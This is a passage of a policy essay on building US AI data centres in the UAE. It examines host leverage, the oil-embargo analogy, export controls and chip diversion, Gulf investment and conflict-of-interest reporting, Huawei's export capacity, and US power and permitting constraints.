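Aschenbrenner estimated that an efficient gas power plant takes about two years to build, so a company starting from nothing will probably need more than a year. A company could manage in a year by renting space or finishing a site already under construction. If the company owns the chips, it might be able to ship them home and would then need only a building and power. If G42 owns them, the company would also have to buy new ones.

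AI companies can use spare capacity for the many experiments that can wait, and could move paying customers onto those chips if needed. The formula therefore probably overstates the loss for an ordinary business, which would drop its least valuable work first. But if AGI is close, research is the work a company would least want to delay.

Spare capacity is also harder to find when everyone needs it at once. Suppose companies could rent 3 percent of the world's compute at short notice. By the projections for early 2028, that would cover the loss of the campus's first gigawatt, which would be about 1 percent of the total, but not the loss of all 5 GW, which would be more than 5 percent.

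In a race, time may matter more than money. If a company's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's does, losing a tenth of it sets the company back about a month, and losing half sets it back seven months. A one-month delay is tolerable for a country with a two-year lead but not for one with a two-month lead. Keeping any one host's share small, as the AI Diffusion Rule's 7 percent limit would have done, therefore removes most of this leverage.

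The host's threats also have to be credible. If it cuts off one tenant, it loses the rent and frightens the others, so an open threat makes sense only when the host wants something very valuable. Small obstructions do the host less harm and are easier to deny. An official can delay an engineer's visa or the permit for the next building, and the company may never know whether the delay was meant as pressure. Such obstructions seem to be the most likely form of Emirati pressure, and the least dangerous.

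So far, there is very little computing at the site to interrupt. The closest precedent is the Iranian attack on Amazon's data centers. Most customers could move their work elsewhere, so an interruption in the Gulf need not be a disaster for ordinary cloud services. A company training its best model at the site would find it harder to move.

### The comparison with oil

Aschenbrenner warned that the United States had "sorely regretted" its dependence on Middle Eastern energy in the 1970s and was about to repeat the mistake.

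In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States because it was supplying Israel in a war. World supply fell by less than a tenth, but the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Spare capacity made the difference then too. An earlier embargo had failed in 1967, partly because American wells could still pump more, but by 1973 they were already producing at full capacity, so a small cut was enough.

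In other respects the comparison is weak. In 1973 the Gulf supplied the scarce good, oil, to its customers. The scarce good in AI is the advanced chip, which American companies supply to the Gulf. The UAE contributes electricity, land and money, all of which exist elsewhere. Oil producers could keep pumping without American permission, but a Gulf state that withheld compute from Americans would need Washington's permission to get the next generation of chips, as it did for the current one.

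The Gulf also has a much smaller share of the world's AI compute than Arab states had of its oil production in 1973. They produced about a third of the oil, while even a finished Abu Dhabi campus would probably have about a twentieth of the compute.

Soliman goes further and argues that losing Gulf data centers wouldn't resemble an oil shock, because companies can copy their systems and move work elsewhere. He adds that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar plan 8 to 10 GW of compute across many sites, grids and operators. But the Abu Dhabi campus accounts for at least half of that capacity, and the original plan put the whole campus on a single site. Earlier in the primer, Soliman writes that compute is scarce and that only a handful of countries can build the best of it. Both claims can be true, but companies can move work easily only if other data centers have spare capacity.

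A data center gives its host more precise leverage than an oil field does. Oil is much the same wherever it comes from, so an embargoed country can buy from someone else, and the embargo raises the price for every buyer. The host of a data center knows which tenant is in which building, so it could cut off OpenAI without affecting Microsoft.

The embargo also gives a reason to doubt that dependence on American protection restrains Gulf rulers. Saudi Arabia joined in 1973 even though it relied on the United States for arms and security. Abu Dhabi was the first to cut off the United States completely. Its rulers cared more about the war than about their American ties, and another regional crisis could put them in the same position. However, the embargo lasted only about five months, and oil producers could sell to other customers in the meantime, while G42 has no comparable second source for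 Nvidia's chips.

### What the United States can withhold

Leverage also runs the other way, and at present the United States probably has more of it.

| What one side can withhold | Who can do it | How soon it hurts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and entry to the site | UAE | At once | Loses the rent and scares other tenants |
| Visas, and permits for later phases | UAE | Over months | Companies can build elsewhere |
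| AI models and software support | American companies | At once for models, later for support | Lose a customer, and perhaps the site |
| New chips | US government | Over a year or two, as old chips fall behind | Doesn't affect chips already there |
| Interceptor missiles and military spare parts | US government | Within weeks in a war | Endangers American forces based there |

The July 2026 rule gave the UAE more privileges that Washington could withdraw. The Jerusalem Post reports that the rule lifted restrictions on support for Emirati drone programs and made it easier to buy some equipment for desalination, power stations and oil production. The UAE gets most of its drinking water from desalination, so losing these privileges would affect much more than AI.

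The best evidence that American leverage works comes from the Biden years. In a September 2025 investigation into the chip negotiations, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*, Alan Estevez, an under secretary of commerce under Biden, recalled warning Sheikh Tahnoun that the UAE would have to choose between American and Chinese technology partners. G42 agreed to remove certain Chinese technology in return for a small number of chips, supplied through Microsoft with limits on their use. But compliance was incomplete. Phenomenal World notes that G42's shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, went to another of Tahnoun's companies.

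In 2025 Washington offered far more chips and asked for less. According to the Times investigation, several American officials wanted the UAE to guarantee in advance that it would cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, replied that further demands could sink the deal and that later talks would settle the security issues. Other negotiators felt that his open support for the sales had taken away their leverage.

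Those officials had a good point about timing. Economists who study mines and oil fields use the term "obsolescing bargain" for the way bargaining power shifts from a foreign investor to the host country once the project is built. Chips soften this effect because, unlike a finished mine, they have to be replaced every few years, so the UAE will need to come back for more. But that helps Washington only if it releases chips in installments. The July rule removed the limit on quantity, so the main remaining leverage of this kind is the renewal of G42's approval, due by April 2027.

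During the 2025 talks, the UAE also tried to reduce its dependence by asking Washington to support a factory in the Emirates run by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Several senior officials refused, and the final deal left the factory out. This refusal may have protected American leverage more than any term on data centers, because a country with its own supply of advanced chips would be much closer to an oil producer's position. Even then, it would need American designs and imported machines.

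### Gulf money in American AI companies

The UAE already has some influence as an investor, wherever the clusters are. Phenomenal World lists much of what Gulf funds have bought:

- **OpenAI:** MGX was one of the main backers of a $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. By early 2026 Sam Altman was reportedly seeking $50 billion or more from Gulf funds.
- **Anthropic:** Mubadala bought much of the stake that the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX had held. The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, joined a $13 billion round in September 2025.
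- **xAI:** MGX and the Qatari fund both joined a $20 billion round.
- **Data centers:** MGX belongs to a group, with Nvidia, Microsoft and others, that is buying the American company Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion.

None of these holdings is known to give a Gulf fund control of an AI company. A minority shareholder usually can't order a company to do anything, and it can't easily take its money back. Its influence comes from the company's hope that it will invest again in the next funding round.

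Dario Amodei described this problem in a July 2025 message to Anthropic's staff that WIRED obtained. The company planned to seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his admission that this would "enrich dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, and that he was "not thrilled about it". He distinguished purely financial investment from deeper ties, but conceded that the hope of more money later could give investors some soft power.

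Amodei's distinction is reasonable, because a fund that owns 2 percent of Anthropic can't cut the power to its servers or enter its data centers. But his memo is evidence against Aschenbrenner's claim to Patel that Gulf capital was unnecessary because America has plenty. That claim was true of Microsoft, which can borrow against its own profits, but less true of younger companies trying to keep up with Microsoft and Google, at least in 2025.

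Gulf buyers have less influence as customers. The UAE has only about 11 million people. Even if it added a gigawatt of data center capacity every year, the annual cost of $37.9 billion, including buildings, would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's chip sales in 2025. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell them to other buyers.

Keeping clusters out of the Gulf would not reduce this investor influence, and might increase it if Gulf funds put the money into American companies and data centers instead, as the matching-investment pledge already provides for. The greater risk comes from combining the roles of landlord and investor. Tahnoun chairs both G42, OpenAI's future landlord, and MGX, so a dispute with G42 may also be a dispute with the source of OpenAI's next few billion dollars.

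### World Liberty Financial

Journalists have also reported that Tahnoun's companies made large payments to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company partly owned by President Trump's family. The Trumps founded it in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, now the president's Middle East envoy.

On 31 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoun had agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty. Good Morning America says the newspaper had reviewed undisclosed corporate documents. Semafor's *UAE royal took stake in Trump family firm, WSJ reports* (2026) says the deal included a payout to the Witkoff family. World Liberty confirmed the transaction to Weiss, whose *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (2026) notes that the two men who signed for the Emirati side also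 held top positions at G42.

The New York Times had already reported on a separate transaction in a September 2025 investigation, for which it interviewed more than 75 people. MGX was investing $2 billion in Binance, a large crypto exchange, and chose to pay in USD1, a digital coin that World Liberty issues and backs with dollars. Phenomenal World wrongly describes this as $2 billion for World Liberty itself. Binance got the investment, while World Liberty got to hold the dollars behind the coins and keep the interest, which would be $80 million a year at 4 percent.

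The reports give this sequence for 2025:

| Date | World Liberty | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| January | Tahnoun's side agrees to buy 49%; a G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, becomes an adviser | The AI Diffusion Rule limits exports to the UAE |
| March | The company announces USD1 | Tahnoun dines at the White House and seeks looser rules |
| April | – | Trump fires six security officials, one of whom had wanted to restrict chip exports |
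| Early May | The company announces MGX's use of USD1 | A new proposal raises the UAE's chips from about 100,000 a year to 500,000 |
| 15 May | – | The two governments announce the campus |

Those named deny any connection. World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, called the idea that the stake had anything to do with chips "100% false" and said Trump and Witkoff had no role in the sale, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). The White House said Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that there are no conflicts of interest, though the Times points out that Trump still benefits from the trust. MGX said it chose USD1 after comparing several coins on business grounds. G42 told the Times it was "grounded in integrity" and committed to safeguards.

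The Times and the White House gave conflicting accounts of Witkoff's role. The Times reported that he argued for giving the UAE the chips while his family's company was securing the USD1 deal. The White House said that officials briefed him on the chip talks but that he did not take part, a distinction that matters under federal ethics rules.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the affair "corruption, plain and simple". The reports don't prove that, and the Times said it found no evidence that anyone explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. The sequence is suspicious, but the chip decision has other explanations. Tahnoun had been asking for chips since the Biden administration, Nvidia wanted to sell them, and Sacks believed that American companies would win by supplying the world. The activist Laura Loomer, who met Trump shortly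 before the April firings, said her objections to the official who wanted chip restrictions had nothing to do with chips. In November 2025, the United States authorized Saudi Arabia's Humain, which these reports don't connect to World Liberty, to buy as many chips as G42.

If the reports are accurate, they establish a serious conflict of interest. The president's family was in business with Tahnoun while he was asking the US government for chips, and the public didn't learn of the $500 million sale for a year. Such a tie can influence officials without an explicit bargain, because everyone involved knows who has invested and who might invest again. It also gives Tahnoun something to lose if he falls out with the Trumps.

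The Jerusalem Post reported that after the July 2026 rule, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it smelled like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme", and the White House again denied any conflict. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Tahnoun and his co-investors also held 49 percent of a new company through which World Liberty is seeking a bank charter. The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026) notes that a federal regulator had given the bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier.

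The stake in World Liberty came four months before the campus announcement, so this kind of influence doesn't come from hosting. If the stake affected policy at all, it helped the UAE become a host. A ban on Gulf clusters would have removed one thing Tahnoun might have wanted to buy, but only disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules deal with the payments themselves. The payments also weaken the case that American leverage will keep the UAE compliant, because that leverage depends on officials being willing to use it.

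## Whether chips or customers would go to China

Opponents of building AI data centers in the Gulf fear that American chips, or access to them over the internet, will reach Chinese companies through the UAE. Defenders such as David Sacks argue that Gulf buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers if Washington refuses to sell to them. Both could be right, since a country can deal with American and Chinese suppliers at the same time, as the UAE did until Washington objected.

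### G42's Chinese partners

In 2020 G42 set up a COVID-19 testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese genetics company BGI and ran trials of a vaccine made by Sinopharm, a Chinese state drugmaker. G42 also worked with Huawei, and its investment arm bought shares in ByteDance. The 2023 New York Times article that Aschenbrenner linked to reported that American intelligence agencies feared G42 could pass American technology and the genetic data of millions of people to China. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. The company rejected the allegations.

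By then G42 had begun to cut its ties with China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both the United States and China. G42 sold its shares in Chinese companies soon afterward, but the ByteDance shares went to another of Sheikh Tahnoun's companies, so that sale changed little. Removing Huawei equipment does more for security, because a supplier's engineers often need access to the building or the network to maintain their equipment. There is no public audit of how much G42 removed.

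In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The New York Times reported that the accompanying binding security agreement included a promise to remove Chinese equipment. According to Reuters, Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London and collect damages if G42 broke its promises. This is better than relying on an Emirati court, and courts in many countries would enforce the award against G42's assets.

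However, damages wouldn't bring back a chip or a stolen file. Microsoft would also have to bring the case against G42, which it partly owns. According to Patel and colleagues, Microsoft is also G42's biggest customer. Microsoft has good reasons to look for violations, since its own models are at risk, but also reasons to settle them quietly. The agreement was made when G42 was getting American AI technology largely through Microsoft, so it may not cover the chips that G42 now buys for itself.

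### What is known about diversion

There is little public evidence that chips have been diverted to China through the UAE. In January 2025 Reuters, citing one unnamed person, reported that organized smugglers had sent AI chips to China from the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore. No public report shows that chips licensed to G42 have ended up in China.

Most recent attention has been on other parts of Asia. Zawya's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports* describes tighter checks on buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Smugglers may prefer those countries, or investigators may have looked harder there. The UAE is still a plausible route. BIS praises Emirati export controls in the Federal Register text of its July 2026 rule but acknowledges that smuggling networks could exploit the country's transport links and new legal status.

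When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some exporters may have concluded that they could supply the foreign branches of Chinese companies without a license. A year later, BIS told them that they still needed one, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, which gives the UAE as an example of where such a branch might be. BIS said that, until further notice, genuine data center operators could keep using the chips they already had, so some chips that exporters should not have shipped may still be running legally.

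The United States now also allows some AI chip sales to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials approve sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. An exporter's total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half its shipments to American customers. In November the Financial Times reported that Washington had approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies (Arab News, *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports*, 2026). Legal sales reduce the incentive to smuggle chips but don't remove it, because the GB300s going to Abu Dhabi are much more powerful than H200s.

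### Smuggling chips and renting them

A Chinese lab can use chips in Abu Dhabi without smuggling them across a border, because it only needs an account with a cloud company to rent them. Its engineers can train a model from Shanghai and download the result while the chips stay where the license requires.

Different checks work against each:

| Check | Against smuggling | Against forbidden renters | Main weakness |
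|---|---|---|---|
| Counting racks | Good, once the chips are installed | Useless | Misses chips lost before delivery |
| Location reports from software on the machine | Fair | Useless | Whoever holds the machine can fake them |
| Timed signals from servers at known locations | Good | Useless | Little experience with it on a large scale |
| Customer checks | Useful when selling chips | Fair | Front companies |
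| Live monitoring of workloads | Fair, since missing chips stop reporting | Fair | G42 runs the system, and encryption can hide the work |

Sacks said that an inspector could prevent diversion by counting the server racks. He is mostly right about smuggling from a large campus. The first 100,000 chips will fill about 1,400 racks, which a small team could count in a day, and a thief would struggle to remove even one rack unnoticed. Inspectors should also check serial numbers, in case someone has swapped the chips for older ones. Counting works less well for small buyers, who may use ordinary servers that fit in a van.

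Patel and colleagues also thought the fear that chips would be diverted to China was overstated, partly because American companies would run most of them, leaving everyone else "a tiny portion of the pie". But by their own figures, G42 would get 100,000 chips a year, or about 200 MW.

The campus's first 200 MW is a small share of the world's compute but a lot for a Chinese lab. In *Dylan Patel* (2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the SemiAnalysis founder estimated that the leading Chinese labs have at most 100 to 200 MW each, except ByteDance, which has much more. Renting 200 MW would at least double the compute of any of the others. He also said that Anthropic used less than 200 MW for about two months to pretrain Mythos, one of the strongest models of 2026. A Chinese lab with the right methods could therefore attempt a training run of that size if it could rent nearly all of the first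 200 MW, and counting racks would not reveal this.

Renting is also less clearly illegal than smuggling. Export controls mainly cover shipments, and a renter never receives a chip. A cloud company can be penalized if it knows that a Chinese customer is training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial work is harder to prohibit under the current rules, so members of Congress have proposed extending them to remote access. The 2025 framework provides for customer checks in the UAE, but the governments haven't published the details.

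In one respect, the published rules are stricter for chips going to China than for chips going to G42. An exporter that wants to sell H200s to a Chinese data center must describe how the data center will screen its customers and give the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. G42 needs no license while it is on the approved list, and the July rule doesn't require a list of remote users. G42's unpublished commitments may be stricter than the rule.

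### Why customer checks can fail

A careful cloud company finds out who owns each customer, checks the names against lists of banned companies, and looks for warning signs, such as a new firm with no products that wants thousands of chips. Patel and colleagues suggested requiring these checks on anyone who rents more than a certain amount of compute.

They also gave a good example of how checks fail. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made most of the silicon for Huawei's AI chips without realizing it, because the orders came through another company, Sophgo. TSMC missed the connection even though it knew the design it was manufacturing, and a cloud company usually knows less about what its customers are doing.

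A threshold also gives customers a reason to split their orders. A Chinese lab could use ten front companies, each renting just under the limit. Splitting would be awkward for a large pretraining run, because its chips constantly exchange data. But Dylan Patel estimates that labs have been using about half their compute for research experiments and only a tenth for developing the final model. Many of those experiments are small enough to run separately.

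G42's monitoring system could help by showing which customers run unusually large or similar jobs. But the encryption that protects a model's weights from a dishonest data center operator also prevents an honest operator from seeing what a renter is running. Although the operator can still see how many chips the renter uses and for how long, it may not be able to tell whether the job is training a Chinese model or, for example, forecasting the weather.

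Checks also have to cover the company's sites in other countries, because counting the racks in Abu Dhabi doesn't show who is renting chips elsewhere. Core42 runs chips in the United States and Africa as well as the UAE, and in 2025 it was planning sites in France and Italy.

### How many chips Huawei can export

The defenders' argument about China depends on China having enough good AI chips to sell and Gulf buyers being willing to switch to them. It also depends on the United States being worse off in that case than if it had supplied the Gulf itself.

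In May 2025 Patel and colleagues judged that Huawei didn't have enough capacity to sell its Ascend chips outside China. Huawei was already trying to, and that year it offered a couple of thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). It offered only its second-best model, because it couldn't make enough of the best one, and it completed no sales.

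By August 2026 Huawei had a little more to offer. It bid to build data centers for the Egyptian government within 12 months, using 1,408 of its top Ascend 950-series chips for training and another 600 chips, possibly older ones, for inference. The sale would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips. Stan estimates that the whole order would match a few hundred top Nvidia chips. If that means 300 to 400, Huawei would need 500,000 to 670,000 chips to match the first 100,000 Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi.

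The State Department tried to organize a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that Egypt announced a 200 MW, $1 billion data center based on Nvidia technology soon after President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September. That price probably excludes most of the chips, since Dylan Patel puts servers and networking alone at $40–50 billion per gigawatt, or at least $8 billion for 200 MW. Malaysia was also considering Huawei chips for a $494 million government project despite an American warning, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026).

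The 2025 judgment therefore needs only a small correction. Huawei can now spare a few thousand chips, which is enough for a government's own AI services but far too few for a gigawatt campus.

This could change by the end of the decade. Dylan Patel expects China to add 5 to 10 GW of domestically made chips in 2028. He thinks it could add 50 GW in 2029, including some foreign chips, though if most were Chinese, the total would match only about 20 GW of American chips. If China exported a tenth of its new capacity each year, and the same ratio applied in both years, foreign customers would get the equivalent of 0.2 to 0.4 GW of American chips in 2028 and 2 GW in 2029. Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's 2028 output is much more pessimistic.

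So a Gulf state that lost access to American chips in 2026 could not have replaced them with Chinese chips on the same scale, but one that lost access in 2029 might have a mediocre Chinese replacement. Inefficient chips would be more tolerable in the Gulf than in most places because electricity there is cheap. The defenders' best argument is therefore about timing. Patel and colleagues saw the deals as a way to win over the Gulf before China could compete, and companies that have written their software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch. But the UAE will have to replace its chips every few years and can reconsider its supplier each time. Washington could also have created the same dependence with fewer chips.

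### Whether the Gulf would switch

When Washington made G42 choose between American and Chinese technology in 2023, G42 chose American. That shows what Emirati leaders prefer when they can get American chips, but not what they would do if they couldn't. Huawei's failed offers in 2025 don't show that either, because Gulf buyers were expecting far better chips from Nvidia.

Lee reports that Chinese technology companies have made dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, including Baidu's research on self-driving cars and Alibaba's work on smart cities. Most appear to be small. The largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company. That is less than 1 percent of what Epoch AI estimates the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will cost.

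Buying Huawei's chips would also be risky for G42. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate American export controls. G42 has more to lose than a Malaysian ministry because it wants to become an American company by April 2027 and get Nvidia's newest products. If the United States refused to supply G42 at all, much of that deterrent would disappear.

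A Gulf state could also buy American chips and still turn to China for models. Saudi Arabia has chosen the Chinese company MiniMax for an Arabic AI model, according to a headline in Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026). By then, the US had already authorized chips for the Saudi company Humain.

The Gulf could also send China money. This seems less worrying than it sounds, because Dylan Patel says China's chip industry already gets more subsidies than the rest of the world's combined. China lacks advanced chips and the machines to make them, which Abu Dhabi can't supply unless the United States and its allies supply them to Abu Dhabi first.

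As long as Chinese labs are short of chips, every chip Huawei exports is one they can't use. Losing a small sale to Huawei might therefore slightly help the United States in a race for AGI, though the revenue and experience would help Huawei later. The loss would hurt the United States more in ordinary commercial competition, which is the main concern of many defenders of the deals.

### Aschenbrenner's two coalitions

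Aschenbrenner told Dwarkesh Patel that the argument about China was "worth taking seriously". In response, he proposed that a narrow coalition of democracies build AGI and share some of the benefits with a broader coalition that included dictatorships. The UAE could use AI products, run the software that recommends posts on social media, or run the previous generation of models.

But he was suspicious of the argument's source. He had heard from several people that OpenAI's leaders once planned to fund AGI by starting a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments, and the warning that the UAE would go to China reminded him of that plan. He admitted that he hadn't seen the memo, so this is hearsay. Even if the story is true, it doesn't affect how many chips Huawei can make.

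Patel objected that Gulf rulers might refuse to settle for older models while Americans built superintelligence. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the program begun in 1953 under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner replied that the UAE wasn't competitive on its own. That explains why it couldn't build AGI alone, but not why it would accept the offer. A better reply is that the UAE has nowhere else to get chips on this scale, at least for the next year or two, because Huawei makes so few.

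The nuclear comparison also shows how a second-tier offer can go wrong. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The UAE could similarly repurpose a large cluster if it owned one, but not if it only bought answers from a model that runs in Texas.

### Where the agreements put the UAE

The UAE fits neither of Aschenbrenner's coalitions:

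| | Democracies that build AGI | Broader coalition | UAE in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models | The newest | The previous generation | No published limit |
| Large clusters of the newest chips | Yes | No | Yes, if the campus goes ahead |
| Role in developing AGI | Builds it | None | No formal role, but may host the clusters |

American export law puts the UAE close to the top, in the same country group as Japan and most of NATO, though private companies there still need approval to get advanced chips. The US military also relies on a company that the Emirati state controls. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi wealth fund, owned 82 percent of GlobalFoundries, a major supplier of chips to the Pentagon, in 2025. (Its most important factories are in democracies, however, so the UAE couldn't seize them with its own police.)

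In its access to AI itself, the UAE falls between Aschenbrenner's two coalitions. It doesn't design the leading American models, and OpenAI can decide which ones to send to Abu Dhabi. But it gets far more than the products and older models that Aschenbrenner would have offered. The January rule lets China buy chips that are a generation old, which treats it a little like a member of his broader coalition.

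Washington could move the UAE closer to the broader coalition without canceling the campus by having American companies run only their older models there. G42 would still have its own new chips, which it could use to train models or rent to others.

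## Whether the United States and its allies can build enough

If the United States couldn't power the clusters itself, keeping them out of the Gulf would mean having fewer of them. Aschenbrenner answered this worry with a calculation about natural gas. The calculation contains a mistake, but a fairly harmless one, because the obstacles American builders faced in 2026 had little to do with fuel.

### The gas arithmetic

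The Marcellus and Utica shale fields, centered on Pennsylvania, were producing about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day when Aschenbrenner wrote. He calculated that this could run just under 150 GW of simple generators around the clock, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to drive a second turbine. His figures imply that simple generators turn about a third of the gas's energy into electricity and combined-cycle plants about 55 percent, and both rates are realistic.

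He then estimated that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, each producing 0.01 billion cubic feet a day. But those wells would produce only 12 billion cubic feet a day, a third of the two fields' output, so by his own rates they would supply only a third of the power:

| | Simple generators | Combined-cycle plants |
|---|---|---|
| Power from 36 billion cubic feet a day | 150 GW | 250 GW |
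| Power from 1,200 new wells | 50 GW | 83 GW |
| New wells needed for 100 GW | 2,400 | 1,440 |
| New wells needed for 5 GW | 120 | 72 |

The mistake makes little difference to his conclusion. He estimated that one rig drills about three wells a month, so the 40 rigs then working in the Marcellus could drill 1,200 wells in ten months. They could drill the corrected number in 12 to 20 months. Output from shale wells falls quickly, so companies would have to keep drilling, as they already do.

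A 100 GW cluster is also far more than anyone will need soon. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), cites an Epoch AI estimate that all the world's AI data centers together will probably use a little over 100 GW by 2030. Powering a replacement for the whole 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus would take 72 to 120 wells, which those 40 rigs could drill in about a month.

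Aschenbrenner correctly judged that fuel would be easy to get and that building enough turbines and generators would be harder. He thought this was still feasible, at a cost of about $100 billion for 100 GW. His estimate of about two years to build a combined-cycle plant was too optimistic.

### Turbines and grid connections

GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, had a backlog of 116 GW at the end of June 2026, up from 100 GW three months earlier. It was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026) in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Its rival Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW and lead times of three years or more, according to Penrod (2026) in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. A company that orders a large turbine today will therefore probably wait longer for it than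 Aschenbrenner allowed for the whole power plant.

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are all expanding gas turbine production, and the Italian company Ansaldo has returned to the American market, according to Sonal Patel (2026) in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*. But Siemens Energy's executives think high demand could last through 2035, as Penrod (2026) reports in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*, so waits for turbines may not shorten much this decade.

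The turbine shortage is a weak argument for building in the Gulf, because a new gas plant in Abu Dhabi needs turbines from the same few manufacturers. The UAE's advantage is that its officials can order state-owned utilities to serve AI data centers first, while an American developer has to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments.

The American grid is slow to expand. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that power plants connected in 2023 had waited five years on average, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers, which raise and lower voltage, take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. The country built about 700 miles of new transmission lines a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 a year in the previous five years.

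Many developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power on site, usually from gas. xAI's Colossus data center in Tennessee uses about 460 MW of gas turbines, and Meta is planning 400 MW of on-site generation in Ohio. Smaller turbines and engines are easier to get than large ones, so developers can usually obtain on-site power within one to two years. However, it costs more than grid power and becomes difficult at gigawatt scale. Most operators treat it as a temporary source until the grid connection is ready.

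Better use of the existing grid could help more than new equipment. Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and most of the time they have spare capacity. The International Energy Agency estimates that if data centers cut their use of the grid 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, the United States and the European Union could connect about 110 GW more of them. A cluster doing research could pause for that long with little disruption, while one serving customers would need batteries or spare capacity elsewhere. Texas already lets power plants connect before all line upgrades are finished, and it connects projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country.

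### Permits and local opposition

Aschenbrenner blamed permits for much of the delay, and Congress has now passed an energy permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December (Geman, *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump*, 2026). President Trump signed it two days later (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

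The permitting law limits the length and scope of environmental reviews and the time opponents have to sue. It protects permits that agencies have already issued, which matters to wind and solar developers who feared that the Trump administration would cancel theirs. It also gives the federal government more power to approve large transmission lines, and aims to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. The Trump administration, which supports the law, expects it to lead to $1.5 trillion of energy investment, according to Portuondo (2026) in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, but agencies still have to write the rules that will put it into effect.

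The law should help with transmission lines, but federal permits rarely stopped data centers. Most developers build on private land and need state and local approval. Dozens of data centers had already been able to skip federal water permits after a court ruling narrowed the Clean Water Act, according to Willson (2026) in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*.

Local opposition has become a bigger problem. Communities blocked or delayed at least 106 American data centers in the first half of 2026, according to a count cited in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026). Planned investment in these projects totaled about $198 billion, slightly more than the full Abu Dhabi campus would cost at Epoch AI's rate. Some of the projects will go ahead later or in another county, so the permanent loss is smaller.

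In the November midterm elections, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers, including at least 17 complete bans. At least nine states elected new Democratic governors who had campaigned on pausing or restricting construction. One of those states is Texas, which has been among the fastest places in the country to build. American developers have kept building quickly largely by choosing friendly states, so they would lose much of that speed if those states became less friendly.

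The opponents have real grievances, including noise, water use and electricity bills. Liu and colleagues quote a BloombergNEF estimate that building every gas plant now planned for an American data center would raise the country's emissions from power generation about 10 percent above their 2025 level. Aschenbrenner called the obstacles "entirely self-made", which suggests that a determined government could remove them. But a county's voters created this obstacle, and the new law leaves local zoning powers in place.

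Companies can probably still find enough willing towns, because they need only a few very large sites and can afford to pay for consent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100 MW data center about $178 million. If that cost scales with capacity, a company should be willing to spend over $1 billion on schools, roads and lower bills to open a 1 GW site three months sooner. Daly and Cooper report that technology companies are already promising to take fewer tax breaks and to be more open with the communities where they want to build.

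### Speed and cost compared

The largest American sites have so far gone up faster than the one in Abu Dhabi:

| Site | Power | Time taken |
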